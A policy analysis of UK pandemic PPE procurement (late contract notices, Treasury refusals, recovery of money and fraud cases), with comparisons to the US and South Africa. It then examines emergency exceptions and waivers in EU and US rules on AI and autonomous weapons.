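The Good Law Project and three opposition MPs took the health secretary to court over the missing notices. In February 2021 the High Court judge Martin Chamberlain ruled that the department had acted unlawfully by missing the 30-day deadline in a substantial number of cases and by failing to follow the government's policy of publishing the contracts themselves.

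Chamberlain accepted that officials had been under great pressure and rejected the claim that the department had adopted a policy of giving publication a low priority. But he held that the public was entitled to know who was receiving the money, and that this mattered just as much in a pandemic. He declared the breach but did not order the department to act, because it was already working through the backlog. The department had published 608 of 708 relevant contracts by the time of the court's final order in March.

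The ruling established that urgency had not excused the delay, but it did not undo any contracts or penalise any officials. The lawsuit probably made the department act faster. Hallett notes that on a few occasions officials published information only after a freedom of information request or a threat of litigation.

Auditors acted sooner than the courts. In November 2020 the National Audit Office, which audits central government, described the High Priority Lane and reported its success rate. Most of the public had never heard of the lane at that point. The department did not name the companies that had won contracts through it until a year later.

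Prompt notices could have influenced later orders, though not the first ones. A notice for a contract awarded in early April was due in early May, when the department was still buying heavily at close to peak prices. Rival suppliers could have seen what it was paying and offered lower prices. Before the department placed its next order with a fashion company, journalists could have asked why such a company was selling masks.

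Ukraine set a much shorter deadline. In March 2020 its parliament exempted COVID-19 purchases from the ordinary competition rules, much as British law did, but buyers had to report each contract within a day on Prozorro, the national online purchasing system. Anyone could download and search the reports, which included prices. Campaigners used the data to compare what different public bodies were paying for the same goods. Buyers still overpaid, but outsiders could find out early enough for other buyers to learn from the mistake.

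Ukraine could do this because its public bodies had been using Prozorro for ordinary purchases since 2016. Buyers entered the details as part of making each purchase, so they did not have to search through mailboxes afterwards.

### Publication under the Procurement Act 2023

The Procurement Act requires a buyer to publish a notice before a direct award, another before signing the contract, and the contract's details afterwards. The Act also introduced a central online platform and a compulsory assessment of conflicts of interest. A new Procurement Review Unit can investigate breaches and recommend changes.

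The advance notice is the most useful of these changes because it gives outsiders a chance to object before the money is committed. But a buyer that failed to publish one notice per contract in 2020 would now have to publish three. Hallett doubts that the platform alone will solve this. Scottish buyers had used a single online platform for years and still published most of their PPE notices late. She wants software that collects the information automatically and warns officials of deadlines.

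### The Treasury's refusal to approve spending afterwards

In December 2020 and January 2021 the health department asked the Treasury for retrospective approval of £13 billion of spending on PPE, about £677 million on storing and moving it, and £400 million on ventilators. The Treasury refused, and Stephen Barclay, the minister responsible, said he was unwilling to agree against a "wider background of unapproved spending".

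The refusal did not recover any money, because the department had already committed it and the contracts remained valid. But the department had to record irregular spending in its accounts, meaning spending outside its authority. The head of the National Audit Office qualified his opinion on the 2020–21 accounts, partly because of spending without Treasury approval. A qualified opinion is seriously embarrassing for a department's senior officials, but it is a weak deterrent during an emergency, when the people placing orders are worried about hospitals running out of gowns.

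Refusing retrospective approval was still better than granting it, because routinely granting it would have taught departments that they could spend first and seek approval later. Many were doing so anyway, and in January 2021, ten months into the pandemic, Barclay was still complaining about last-minute and retrospective requests.

The government caused some of the urgency itself. In July 2020 Theodore Agnew, a minister who had to approve large purchases, had less than a day to consider spending more than £1 billion on laboratories. He asked why, when everyone had known for at least three and a half months that testing was vital. Ministers had kept changing the target for the number of tests, so officials had to redraft the business case each time.

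Ministers have a more formal way to override objections to spending, called a ministerial direction. It is a written order to go ahead with a plan that the department's most senior official believes is improper, poor value or unworkable. The order protects the official and leaves a record. But Tom Hayhoe, whom the Treasury appointed as Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner in December 2024, found in *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (HM Treasury, 2025) that departments often treated a direction as the end of the discussion.

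Hayhoe wanted officials working under a direction on fraud risk to report every four months until the spending was back within the normal rules. He told MPs, in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), that a direction should expire automatically or at least face a review. The UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026) accepts this only in part, on the grounds that a separate reporting system for fraud would add complexity. It relies instead on a rule that departments must return to normal "at the earliest opportunity", which is easier to postpone than a fixed deadline.

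### Getting money back from suppliers

The department's emergency buying operation placed 394 PPE contracts outside the usual supply chain. It initially held back stock from 176 of them, worth £3.9 billion. It resolved most of these cases when suppliers sent the missing documents, replaced the goods or returned cash. In some cases the department accepted that the goods had been usable on arrival but had since expired. That left 64 contracts in dispute, originally worth £1.479 billion.

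Hayhoe reviewed the disputes that were still open when he took office and discussed the harder cases with the department's outside lawyers. He endorsed dropping claims on 49 contracts worth £762 million, about half the original value in dispute, because the department was unlikely to recover enough to justify the cost. By December 2025, eight contracts worth £325 million were still open. The government might also recover something from the liquidators of seven failed suppliers, whose disputed contracts were worth £95 million.

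Some of the abandoned claims failed because officials had been careless when they signed the contracts. In some contracts, the schedules, which set out what the supplier had to deliver, were missing or digitally corrupted. Others did not name the country whose courts would settle a dispute. Accepting a high price is reasonable in an emergency, but opening an attachment before signing takes a few minutes and would have made a later claim much stronger.

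Other claims failed because the supplier was in China, where the department saw little prospect of enforcing a claim, or had become untraceable. Better vetting would have identified some of these problems beforehand, but at the height of the shortage the department might have bought from Chinese suppliers even knowing that it had little prospect of enforcing a claim against them.

Over-ordering caused most of the remaining problems. The department had bought so much that some goods sat in shipping containers for two years before anyone inspected them. By then the supplier could argue that poor storage had caused the defect, and laboratories disagreed about whether gowns were sterile. Some goods passed their use-by dates before anybody found a fault.

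The quantities bought undermined even claims over clearly defective goods. To win damages, a buyer normally has to show a loss. Gowns made up 84% of the value in dispute, and by March 2023 the department had about nine years' supply of them, many of which would expire long before a hospital needed them. A supplier could therefore argue that the department would never have used the gowns and had lost nothing.

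Hayhoe's review also found that High Priority Lane contracts made up 27% of the value of unresolved disputes but 32% of the value of resolved contracts, although they had shown more quality problems earlier. He suggests that the lane's suppliers may have been more willing to settle. This does not justify the lane, but it complicates the case against it, since contracts that went wrong in 2020 did not always end in a financial loss.

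Winning all of these disputes in full would have recovered less than a sixth of the nearly £10 billion wasted on PPE. Most of the waste came from goods that the government had received but did not need, or that had fallen in price, and suppliers owed no refunds for either. The most effective recovery measure was therefore to renegotiate orders before delivery. The department began doing this in August 2020 and cancelled £0.7 billion of orders, about as much as it later gave up in court claims.

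### Fraud, prosecutions and the time limit

According to Hallett, the department estimates that it lost £256 million to PPE fraud and that its anti-fraud unit had recovered about £63 million by December 2024. Hayhoe cites a higher estimate of £324 million from the department's 2023–24 accounts. That is only 2.4% of spending on PPE, but he points out that it equals 8.5% of what the PPE actually used would have cost at normal prices. The true figure may be higher still, because the government disposed of a lot of surplus stock without checking whether it was faulty.

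Preventing fraud worked better than pursuing it, even though few people were assigned to either. The health department's anti-fraud unit had ten officials, only six of whom had accredited investigative skills. The Cabinet Office's counter-fraud team estimates that it helped to prevent £139 million in losses. From May 2020 the National Crime Agency checked 6,269 companies against its intelligence on fraud and passed on information about 40 higher-risk suppliers. Estimates of prevented losses are uncertain because nobody can observe fraud that did not happen, but these checks took days and did not depend on finding the money afterwards.

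The Serious Fraud Office received 195 referrals about suspected fraud in PPE and test kits but has not prosecuted anyone as a result. The Crown Prosecution Service told the inquiry that it knew of only one criminal investigation into PPE purchasing in England and Wales. Police and prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland had none on record. Some people have gone to court for misusing money meant for PPE, as the National Crime Agency's *‘Show me the money!’ Fraudsters sentenced after spending PPE supply money* records, but such cases are rare.

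Prosecutions can be few even when investigators do their job well, because a referral is only a suspicion and a late or defective delivery is not necessarily a crime. But investigators also started late. Hayhoe found that evidence had degraded, officials had moved on and suspects had sent money abroad. He also argued that governments rely too much on criminal cases, which are expensive and recover little, when civil claims and bans on company directors require a lower standard of proof.

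The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), did better. It ran support schemes for workers and restaurants, and it has recovered £1.3 billion of the £1.8 billion the government has got back from all pandemic fraud and error. It already had legal powers to reclaim money and detailed records on the people it paid, so it could compare claims with earlier tax returns. The PPE buyers often knew little about a supplier beyond what the supplier had told them.

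Civil claims normally expire after six years, so some of the government's other claims would have lapsed from March 2026. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, which became law in December 2025, extended the limit to 12 years for claims over COVID-19 fraud against public authorities. It also gave the Public Sector Fraud Authority, set up in 2022, powers to demand information, search premises and impose civil penalties. The government planned to start using these powers in autumn 2026 and to evaluate the first results in spring 2027. The longer limit does not solve the problem of missing contract schedules or suppliers who have disappeared.

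### PPE Medpro

The best-known claim, against PPE Medpro, shows how little a government can gain from winning in court. The company was founded in 2020 and got its first government contract, for masks, through the High Priority Lane after Michelle Mone, then a Conservative member of the House of Lords, recommended it. It later agreed to supply sterile surgical gowns for about £122 million. The government rejected the gowns and sued at the end of 2022.

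On 1 October 2025 the High Court ruled that PPE Medpro had breached the contract because it had not shown that the gowns had gone through a validated sterilisation process. The court ordered it to pay £122 million plus interest, about £148 million in total. The type of fault probably helped the government, because sterilisation records date from manufacture and the supplier could not blame a missing one on storage in a British warehouse. The court awarded the money even though the department had years' worth of gowns, so a buyer's oversupply does not always defeat a claim.

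Jones (2026), in *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions*, reports that PPE Medpro had less than £1 million on its balance sheet and went into liquidation in December 2025. HMRC has also claimed £39 million in tax from the company. The liquidators, who must collect what the company is owed, have sued six people and five companies linked to it. Those sued include Mone and her husband, Doug Barrowman, who were never directors of the company. Barrowman confirmed in 2023 that he was its ultimate owner, and Mone said she was a beneficiary of a trust that had received some of its profits. Both have denied wrongdoing.

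The government had received nothing a year after the payment deadline, according to *It's been a year since Tory peer Michelle Mone-linked PPE firm missed* (Mahmood, 2026), an article on a left-wing news site. The liquidators' case may still produce some money. But a buyer dealing with a new company with few assets needs protection before it pays, such as a guarantee from the owners or a bank, or a right to withhold part of the price until it has inspected the goods. Some sellers would have refused such terms in April 2020, when other governments were offering cash. Buyers could insist on them more easily once the worst shortages had passed.

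The National Crime Agency is also conducting a criminal investigation into PPE Medpro. Hallett has therefore withheld her findings on how the company won its contracts until any legal proceedings are over. This avoids prejudicing a trial, but the public still lacks an official account of the most controversial PPE purchase more than six years later.

### The United States and South Africa

The United States set up its oversight much earlier, in March 2020, when Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee in the same law that authorised about $2 trillion of relief spending. The committee brings together inspectors general, the independent watchdogs of federal departments, and combines data that they could not easily compare on their own. In January 2023 it reported that applicants had used more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic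 loans and grants. Congress has extended the committee's term to 2034.

In August 2022 Congress gave prosecutors and civil authorities ten years to bring cases over fraud in the two main pandemic loan schemes for small businesses. Britain extended its own time limit more than three years later, a few months before the first claims would have expired.

By April 2024 the US Justice Department and its partners had charged more than 3,500 defendants and seized or forfeited over $1.4 billion. Congressional auditors counted about 2,500 convictions by the end of that year. The closest British comparison is enforcement over pandemic business loans, which by June 2026 had led to criminal penalties or other successful criminal outcomes against 86 people and bans on 2,940 company directors. The United States has about five times the population and spent more, but these differences do not fully explain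 the gap in criminal cases.

The American record on money is much less impressive. The same auditors estimated that unemployment benefit fraud cost between $100 billion and $135 billion, so the $1.4 billion from all the schemes equals little more than 1% of the loss in unemployment benefits. Most of the American cases also concerned loans and benefits, where a false statement on an application is often enough to prove fraud, whereas it is harder to prove that a mask supplier never intended to deliver.

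One American purchasing case ended quickly. Robert Stewart, a Virginia businessman, won federal contracts worth more than $35 million for masks he falsely claimed to have. The Department of Veterans Affairs had agreed to pay only on delivery, so it could cancel its contract without having to recover any money. Stewart pleaded guilty and received a 21-month prison sentence in June 2021.

South Africa relied more on civil claims. In July 2020 President Cyril Ramaphosa authorised the Special Investigating Unit, a state body that investigates misuse of public money, to examine all COVID-19 purchasing. The unit can bring civil cases before the Special Tribunal, which opened in 2019 and hears only the unit's cases. The tribunal can cancel a contract if officials broke the purchasing rules, even without proof that the supplier committed fraud, and can order the supplier to repay money. In the British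 case over the High Priority Lane, by contrast, the judge found unlawful treatment but granted no remedy.

The tribunal acted fast enough to secure money before it disappeared. In August 2020 it froze bank accounts connected with Ledla, a company that had received a PPE contract in Gauteng province. In December it ordered the forfeiture of R38.7 million, then worth about £1.9 million. Ledla fought the order up to the Constitutional Court.

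The unit's final report, which Ramaphosa published in January 2022, covered 5,467 contracts worth R14.3 billion. The unit judged 62% of the contracts it had finished examining to be irregular and referred 386 matters to prosecutors. It expected to recover R551.5 million in cash and assets but had collected only R34.2 million, about 6% of that amount. Even when an early freeze protects the money, the dispute over it can still be long.

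### What the public inquiry added

Hallett published her procurement report on 14 July 2026, more than six years after the contracts it examines. A public inquiry can compel witnesses and obtain internal documents, and this one collected more than 250 statements and about 59,000 documents on procurement. Without this evidence, the public would know much less about how officials treated offers from well-connected suppliers. However, a public inquiry cannot convict anyone or order a supplier to repay money.

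No official body had the job of both investigating corruption and recovering money. Hayhoe's remit covered fraud but not corruption, although Labour had first proposed the role as a corruption commissioner. He told the Public Accounts Committee that there appeared to have been some cronyism but that it had not necessarily led to fraud. Hallett found no cronyism in the final decisions to award contracts. The UK Anti-Corruption Coalition (2026) complains that the government has taken only one supplier to court, and it wants a proper investigation of every contract with several warning signs. Such investigations would be worthwhile where good records survive, but Hayhoe's experience suggests that it is too late for many other contracts.

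In her tenth recommendation, Hallett rules out another priority lane and asks all four governments to automate the collection of contract information and to publish award notices regardless of where the supplier is based. Before the next pandemic, each health department should also agree with its finance ministry how they will examine and approve emergency spending.

The last of these would have made the most difference to the Treasury's dispute with the health department, since neither side knew in March 2020 what information the other would need or accept. The Treasury has already published guidance for all departments on spending in a crisis, but this does not replace an agreement between two departments, with limits and response times that both have practised using.

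The recommendation does not cover how to recover money. The measures that could have helped most, such as usable contract schedules, prompt inspection and payment on delivery where the market allows it, have to be in place before a dispute begins. A government spokesperson said ministers would consider the findings in detail and "respond in due course", according to Healthcare Management's *UK procurement unprepared for pandemic, Covid Inquiry finds*. The inquiry normally asks for a response within six months, so one would be due by January 2027.

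## Emergency exceptions in civilian AI rules

Most exceptions to the EU's AI rules require a serious reason, such as a threat to life. In the United States, a federal agency's chief AI officer can waive safety practices that would hinder critical work, even when there is no emergency.

### High-risk systems before their assessment is finished

Article 46 of the EU AI Act contains a derogation, or permitted departure from a rule, that allows a high-risk system into use before the provider has finished the conformity assessment. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, grants the permission, which is valid only in that country. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* lists the grounds as exceptional reasons of public security, or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructural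 assets.

Permission under Article 46 lasts for a limited period while the provider completes the formal assessment. The authority may grant it only after concluding that the system meets the Act's standards for high-risk systems, such as those on data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Because these standards still apply, Article 46 is much stricter than the American antibody test policy of March 2020, which set no performance standard.

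Article 46 does not describe a faster test to replace the assessment, so an authority with few technical staff may have to rely on the provider's own documents.

Article 46 may also matter less often than its wording suggests. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as ranking job applicants, providers carry out the ordinary assessment themselves. A provider in a hurry would probably speed up that assessment rather than request a derogation and invite an authority's scrutiny. Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main listed use for which an outside body may have to do the assessment. Providers of AI in medical devices and some other regulated products can use only the derogations in the laws on those products.

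The authority must tell the European Commission and all other member states about each permission. If nobody objects within 15 calendar days, the permission counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the permission breaks EU law, the Commission consults the country and the companies involved and then decides. The authority must withdraw a permission that the Commission finds unjustified. Unlike the British rules on direct awards, this process gives the later review to people who had no part in the original decision. However, Article 46 does not require anyone to tell the public, and police forces can keep sensitive operational data out of the notice.

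### Starting first and asking afterwards

Article 46 lets police and civil protection authorities start using a high-risk system without first getting permission if the situation is urgent for exceptional reasons of public security, or if there is a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after the use, "without undue delay". If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and discard all the results.

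This is a break-glass exception, and a refusal has more effect than the British Treasury's refusal to approve PPE spending after the fact. But discarding a result does not reverse what people did because of it. If a system points police to a flat and they search it, deleting the address changes little for the person who lives there. Deletion may also remove the evidence a reviewer would need to check whether the system was accurate.

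Article 46 does not define "undue delay" and sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so a system could run for weeks before anyone outside the police force examines it. Unlike the British purchasing test, the article also includes no check on whether the police caused the urgency, so a force that put off an assessment for a year can rely on the same grounds as one facing a new threat.

### Urgent use of live facial recognition

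Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans certain uses of AI, prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* also allows them to use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of certain crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

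Even for these purposes, police can use live facial recognition only in countries that have passed a law permitting it. A court or an independent administrative authority must normally authorise each use beforehand and limit its duration, area and the people sought. In an urgent case, the police may start without authorisation, but they must request it within 24 hours. If the request is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data, results and outputs.

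The urgency clause also lets police start using the system before registering it in an EU database. They must still assess its effects on fundamental rights first, which is reasonable because a force can do most of that work before any emergency. Police must notify two regulators of each use, and no authority may make a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

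A deadline of 24 hours is much better than "without undue delay", since anyone can tell whether the police have missed it. But many of the events where police might want to use the technology are shorter than that. They could scan the crowd at a two-hour football match and ask for authorisation the next morning. The judge could then order them to delete the data but could not prevent the scan.

### The national security exclusion

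Article 2 of the EU AI Act fully exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by government bodies or private contractors. The main reason is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

The EU AI Act's national security exemption has no trigger and no end date. The Act requires no substitute check, record or review, so any oversight has to come from national law. The exemption still matters in an emergency because officials can use it more easily than the exceptions with conditions. An interior ministry that describes a system as a national security tool does not have to notify the Commission or seek a judge's approval within 24 hours.

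The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the exclusion. If an intelligence agency passes its system to the police for ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies to that use. The EU's Court of Justice has also held, in cases about communications data, that a government cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. But nobody can challenge the other use until they discover it, and the Act does not require a government to disclose that it is relying on the exclusion.

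### What the July 2026 regulation changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the Act was due to apply. It did not change the national security exclusion, Article 46 or the rules on live facial recognition. Its main change was to postpone the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

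| Provision | When it applies |
|---|---|
| National security exclusion (Article 2) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Limits on live facial recognition (Article 5) | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Derogation from conformity assessment (Article 46) | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses | From 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2028 |

Article 46 has therefore taken effect before the duties it allows exceptions to. Its start date is 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 46*, and the new regulation did not change it. But the rules that define high-risk systems and require providers to have them assessed do not apply yet, so authorities have no requirement to exempt providers from. National authorities could use the time to work out how they would check a system quickly.

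The postponement sets aside far more checks than Article 46 probably ever will. The European Union attributed it to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up the national authorities meant to enforce the rules. These are fair reasons not to enforce duties that companies could not yet meet, although governments were to blame for some of the delay. The postponement also has fixed end dates, and legislators adopted it openly.

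Its effects will last beyond those dates, however. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling the same model. A company that launches recruitment software in November 2027 could sell it for years without the conformity assessment that a rival launching in January 2028 would need. Frequent updates will probably bring many systems under the rules sooner. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

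### Waivers in US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set the main rules for US federal agencies' own use of AI. The memorandum, usually known as M-25-21, comes from Russell Vought, head of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees the agencies. It excludes national security systems, and its safety practices do not bind the intelligence agencies.

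The memorandum calls AI high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It presumes that AI meets this definition when it is a principal basis for what an agency does in any of 15 categories of use, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and hiring federal staff. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to high-impact AI: test the system before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal, and collect feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do this or stop using the system.

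Only the agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice, and the officer cannot delegate the decision. Each waiver must concern a specific AI application or component. The officer must find in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system in its context, that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

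The first of these findings makes sense. If a hospital's existing warning system has failed, a month of testing the replacement could be more dangerous than using it immediately. The second is much looser because it requires no urgency or danger. An agency that has not trained its staff could claim that stopping a system to train them would disrupt critical work.

The record-keeping duties are better than the trigger. The officer must track all waivers centrally and report each one to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) within 30 days, with its scope, justification and evidence. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* also requires an agency that keeps a use secret to publish how many uses have waivers and how many practices it has waived for each.

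A waiver has no end date, but the agency's chief AI officer must certify every year that it is still valid, much as American presidents renew national emergencies. OMB receives a report but does not have to approve the waiver. The chief AI officer is also responsible for promoting the agency's use of AI, which gives the officer a reason to find safety practices too burdensome.

Some agencies have added their own restrictions on waivers. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings and purchasing, sends waiver requests to a board of senior officials as well as the chief AI officer. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

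The waiver test in the new memorandum is worded almost identically to the one in President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum. Langevin describes the new test as more permissive, but any difference is more likely to come from how agencies apply it. Her claim about pilot projects, which the new memorandum exempts from the minimum practices, is better supported. A pilot must be limited in scale and duration, and the chief AI officer must approve it, but the memorandum sets no maximum scale or duration. An agency could therefore run a system as a pilot for a long time without needing a waiver.

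### What happened at the April 2026 deadline

FedScoop contacted 28 federal agencies about the AI risk management deadline and compared their answers with their published lists of AI uses (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Reported complying for 90 high-impact uses in operation; withdrew four others from operation |
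| Labor | Reported complying for its one high-impact use |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its list showed unfinished monitoring plans and no completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses |
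| General Services Administration | Said it had not had to end any use, but its list did not give risk levels |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no update and did not respond |

The deadline clearly had some effect, since Veterans Affairs would probably not have withdrawn four uses that month without it. But these are the agencies' own reports, and NASA's case shows that an agency can call itself compliant while its published list suggests otherwise. Some of the agencies with the most power over people gave no answer. Homeland Security was using Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them from a database. The department was partly shut down in a budget dispute at the time,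 but it had known about the deadline for a year. It published its updated list in July, FedScoop reports.

Very few waivers are public. FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention any, and it described only one in use, at the Department of Energy. The waiver excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the review requirement already did not apply to it.

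So few waivers could mean that agencies followed the practices, which may be true at Veterans Affairs, or that they had easier ways to avoid the practices. The memorandum sets no penalty for missing the deadline and has no procedure for extending it. Under the 2024 rules, OMB could extend an agency's deadline, and FedScoop reports that it approved five short extensions for Homeland Security. An agency that was not ready in April 2026 could stop using a system, justify a waiver in writing, miss the deadline or decide that the system was not high-impact.

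### Reclassification

If an agency decides that a system is not high-impact, all seven practices stop applying. A waiver for the same system would need a risk assessment, a report to OMB and yearly renewal. Reclassification needs none of these, so it can work as an exception that leaves almost no public record.

Reclassifying an AI use as not high-impact is often correct. The Department of Energy reclassified two uses, both versions of Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An office assistant that drafts emails is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records management system, which also sounds reasonable. If every use were labeled high-impact, reviewers would spend their time on harmless software.

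Other cases are harder to accept. In January 2026, FedScoop reported that Homeland Security had decided several of its AI uses were not high-impact, although the rules presume that they are. One was ELITE, a Palantir tool for producing leads. The department reasoned that ELITE outputs only standardised address data, and that this data is not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. But if officers go to the address the tool gives them, a mistake could bring them to the wrong person's home.

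The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, took this reasoning further in August 2026. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reports that OPM told agencies the use of AI to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. In OPM's view, the AI is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, examines the reasoning and adopts the result. OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said agencies had been too cautious.

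OPM's argument works if officials review each case. If a tool ranks 500 applicants and an official reads only the top 20, nobody has independently reviewed the other 480, and the tool was the main reason for rejecting them. Under OPM's own test, that use should count as high-impact. Reclassifying it as not high-impact removes the duties to test and monitor the tool, which would be the best way to find out whether officials are simply accepting its rankings. Vought also states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

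An official who decides that a use in one of the 15 categories is not high-impact must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, who can overrule it and must show it to OMB on request. The memorandum also tells agencies to publish a summary of each such decision. However, OMB's reporting instructions explain how to report and publish waivers but not these decisions. The only related field in the public lists is whether each use is high-impact.

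Outside reviewers have started to question the classifications. The Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in April 2026. In September, its inspector general said that the agency needed to classify its uses better, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). This shows that an inspector can examine a decision the public cannot see, though it does not prove that any particular use was misclassified.

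### Homeland Security's power to waive its own bans

Homeland Security has since given its chief AI officer a broader power. *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that a directive in force since September 2026 lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on uses such as improper large-scale surveillance of individuals.

A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the officer cannot use it to avoid M-25-21. But the directive's bans go beyond the seven minimum practices, and M-25-21's reporting duties apply only to waivers of those practices, so the public may not find out if the officer waives a ban. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects that the directive provides for no independent review, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date.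 Wilkinson does not report that the officer has used the waiver power.

### The exceptions compared

The table leaves out Homeland Security's directive, which applies to only one department.

| Exception | Trigger | Scope | Substitute check | Record | End | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 46, with permission | An exceptional reason such as public security, accepted by a national authority | Completing the conformity assessment before use | The authority must conclude that the system meets the standards | Notice to the Commission and other member states | A limited period, with no fixed maximum | Objections within 15 days, after which the Commission may decide |
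| Article 46, starting first | Police or civil protection officials judge the case urgent | The assessment and the permission before use | None until the authority decides | A request during or after use, without undue delay | Immediate stop if the authority refuses | The national authority, then as above |
| Article 5, urgent facial recognition | Police judge the case urgent and have a permitted purpose | Authorisation and registration before use | None, but the rights assessment still comes first | A request within 24 hours and notice to two regulators | Immediate stop on refusal; otherwise the limits in the authorisation | A court or independent authority |
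| Article 2, national security | None | The whole Act | None | None | None | Only under national law |
| M-25-21 waiver | The chief AI officer finds higher overall risk or an unacceptable impediment to critical work | One or more minimum practices for one system | None | Central tracking, a report to OMB within 30 days and a public summary | None, but yearly certification | No outside approval; OMB receives the report |
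| M-25-21 reclassification | An official decides that the AI is not high-impact | All seven minimum practices | None | A written explanation for presumed categories; OMB gave no instructions for publishing it | None | The chief AI officer may overrule it, and OMB may ask to see it |

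## Waivers of AI review in the US military

The civilian waiver rules do not cover weapons. The US Defense Department's own policy on weapons that can choose their targets allows a waiver of senior officials' review in cases of "urgent military need". Since January 2026 the department has also planned a board that can waive many of the other requirements that slow down AI.

The weapons policy is the Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can pick out and attack targets by itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that the policy does not ban such weapons, contrary to a number of news reports. The policy requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use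 of force". A commander can meet that standard by deciding when, where and why to launch a weapon, without approving each shot.

### Which weapons need senior review

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops use it in operations. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer, take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

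Before development, the officials check that the design meets a basic requirement: the weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intends or, if it cannot, stop or prompt an operator for instructions. They also check how the design limits the risk to people and objects other than its targets, and whether there are plans for realistic tests. Before fielding, they check the test results, the operators' training and a full legal review, and whether engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets change substantially.

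Many weapons are exempt, and the largest group is probably semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt if they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles, and an operator can stop them. A similar exemption covers weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The last exemption covers weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

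Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon like this can avoid senior review as long as nobody intends it to work autonomously. This resembles the reclassification of civilian AI systems, although commanders need approval to switch such a weapon to autonomous use later.

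The category is also hard to apply in combat. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks of a certain model in general. Just Security discusses a hypothetical case in which an operator sends a swarm of drones at a formation and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the operator still selected the targets.

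### The waiver for urgent military need

The waiver takes up one sentence of the directive. Any of the four officials who take part in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-in-command, to waive them in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgent military need or require a written justification, an end date or a later review.

Only one official has to request a waiver, so a waiver could let a weapon proceed even after a reviewer had refused to approve it. The deputy secretary would probably hear about the refusal, but the directive does not require anyone to ask the other reviewers for their views.

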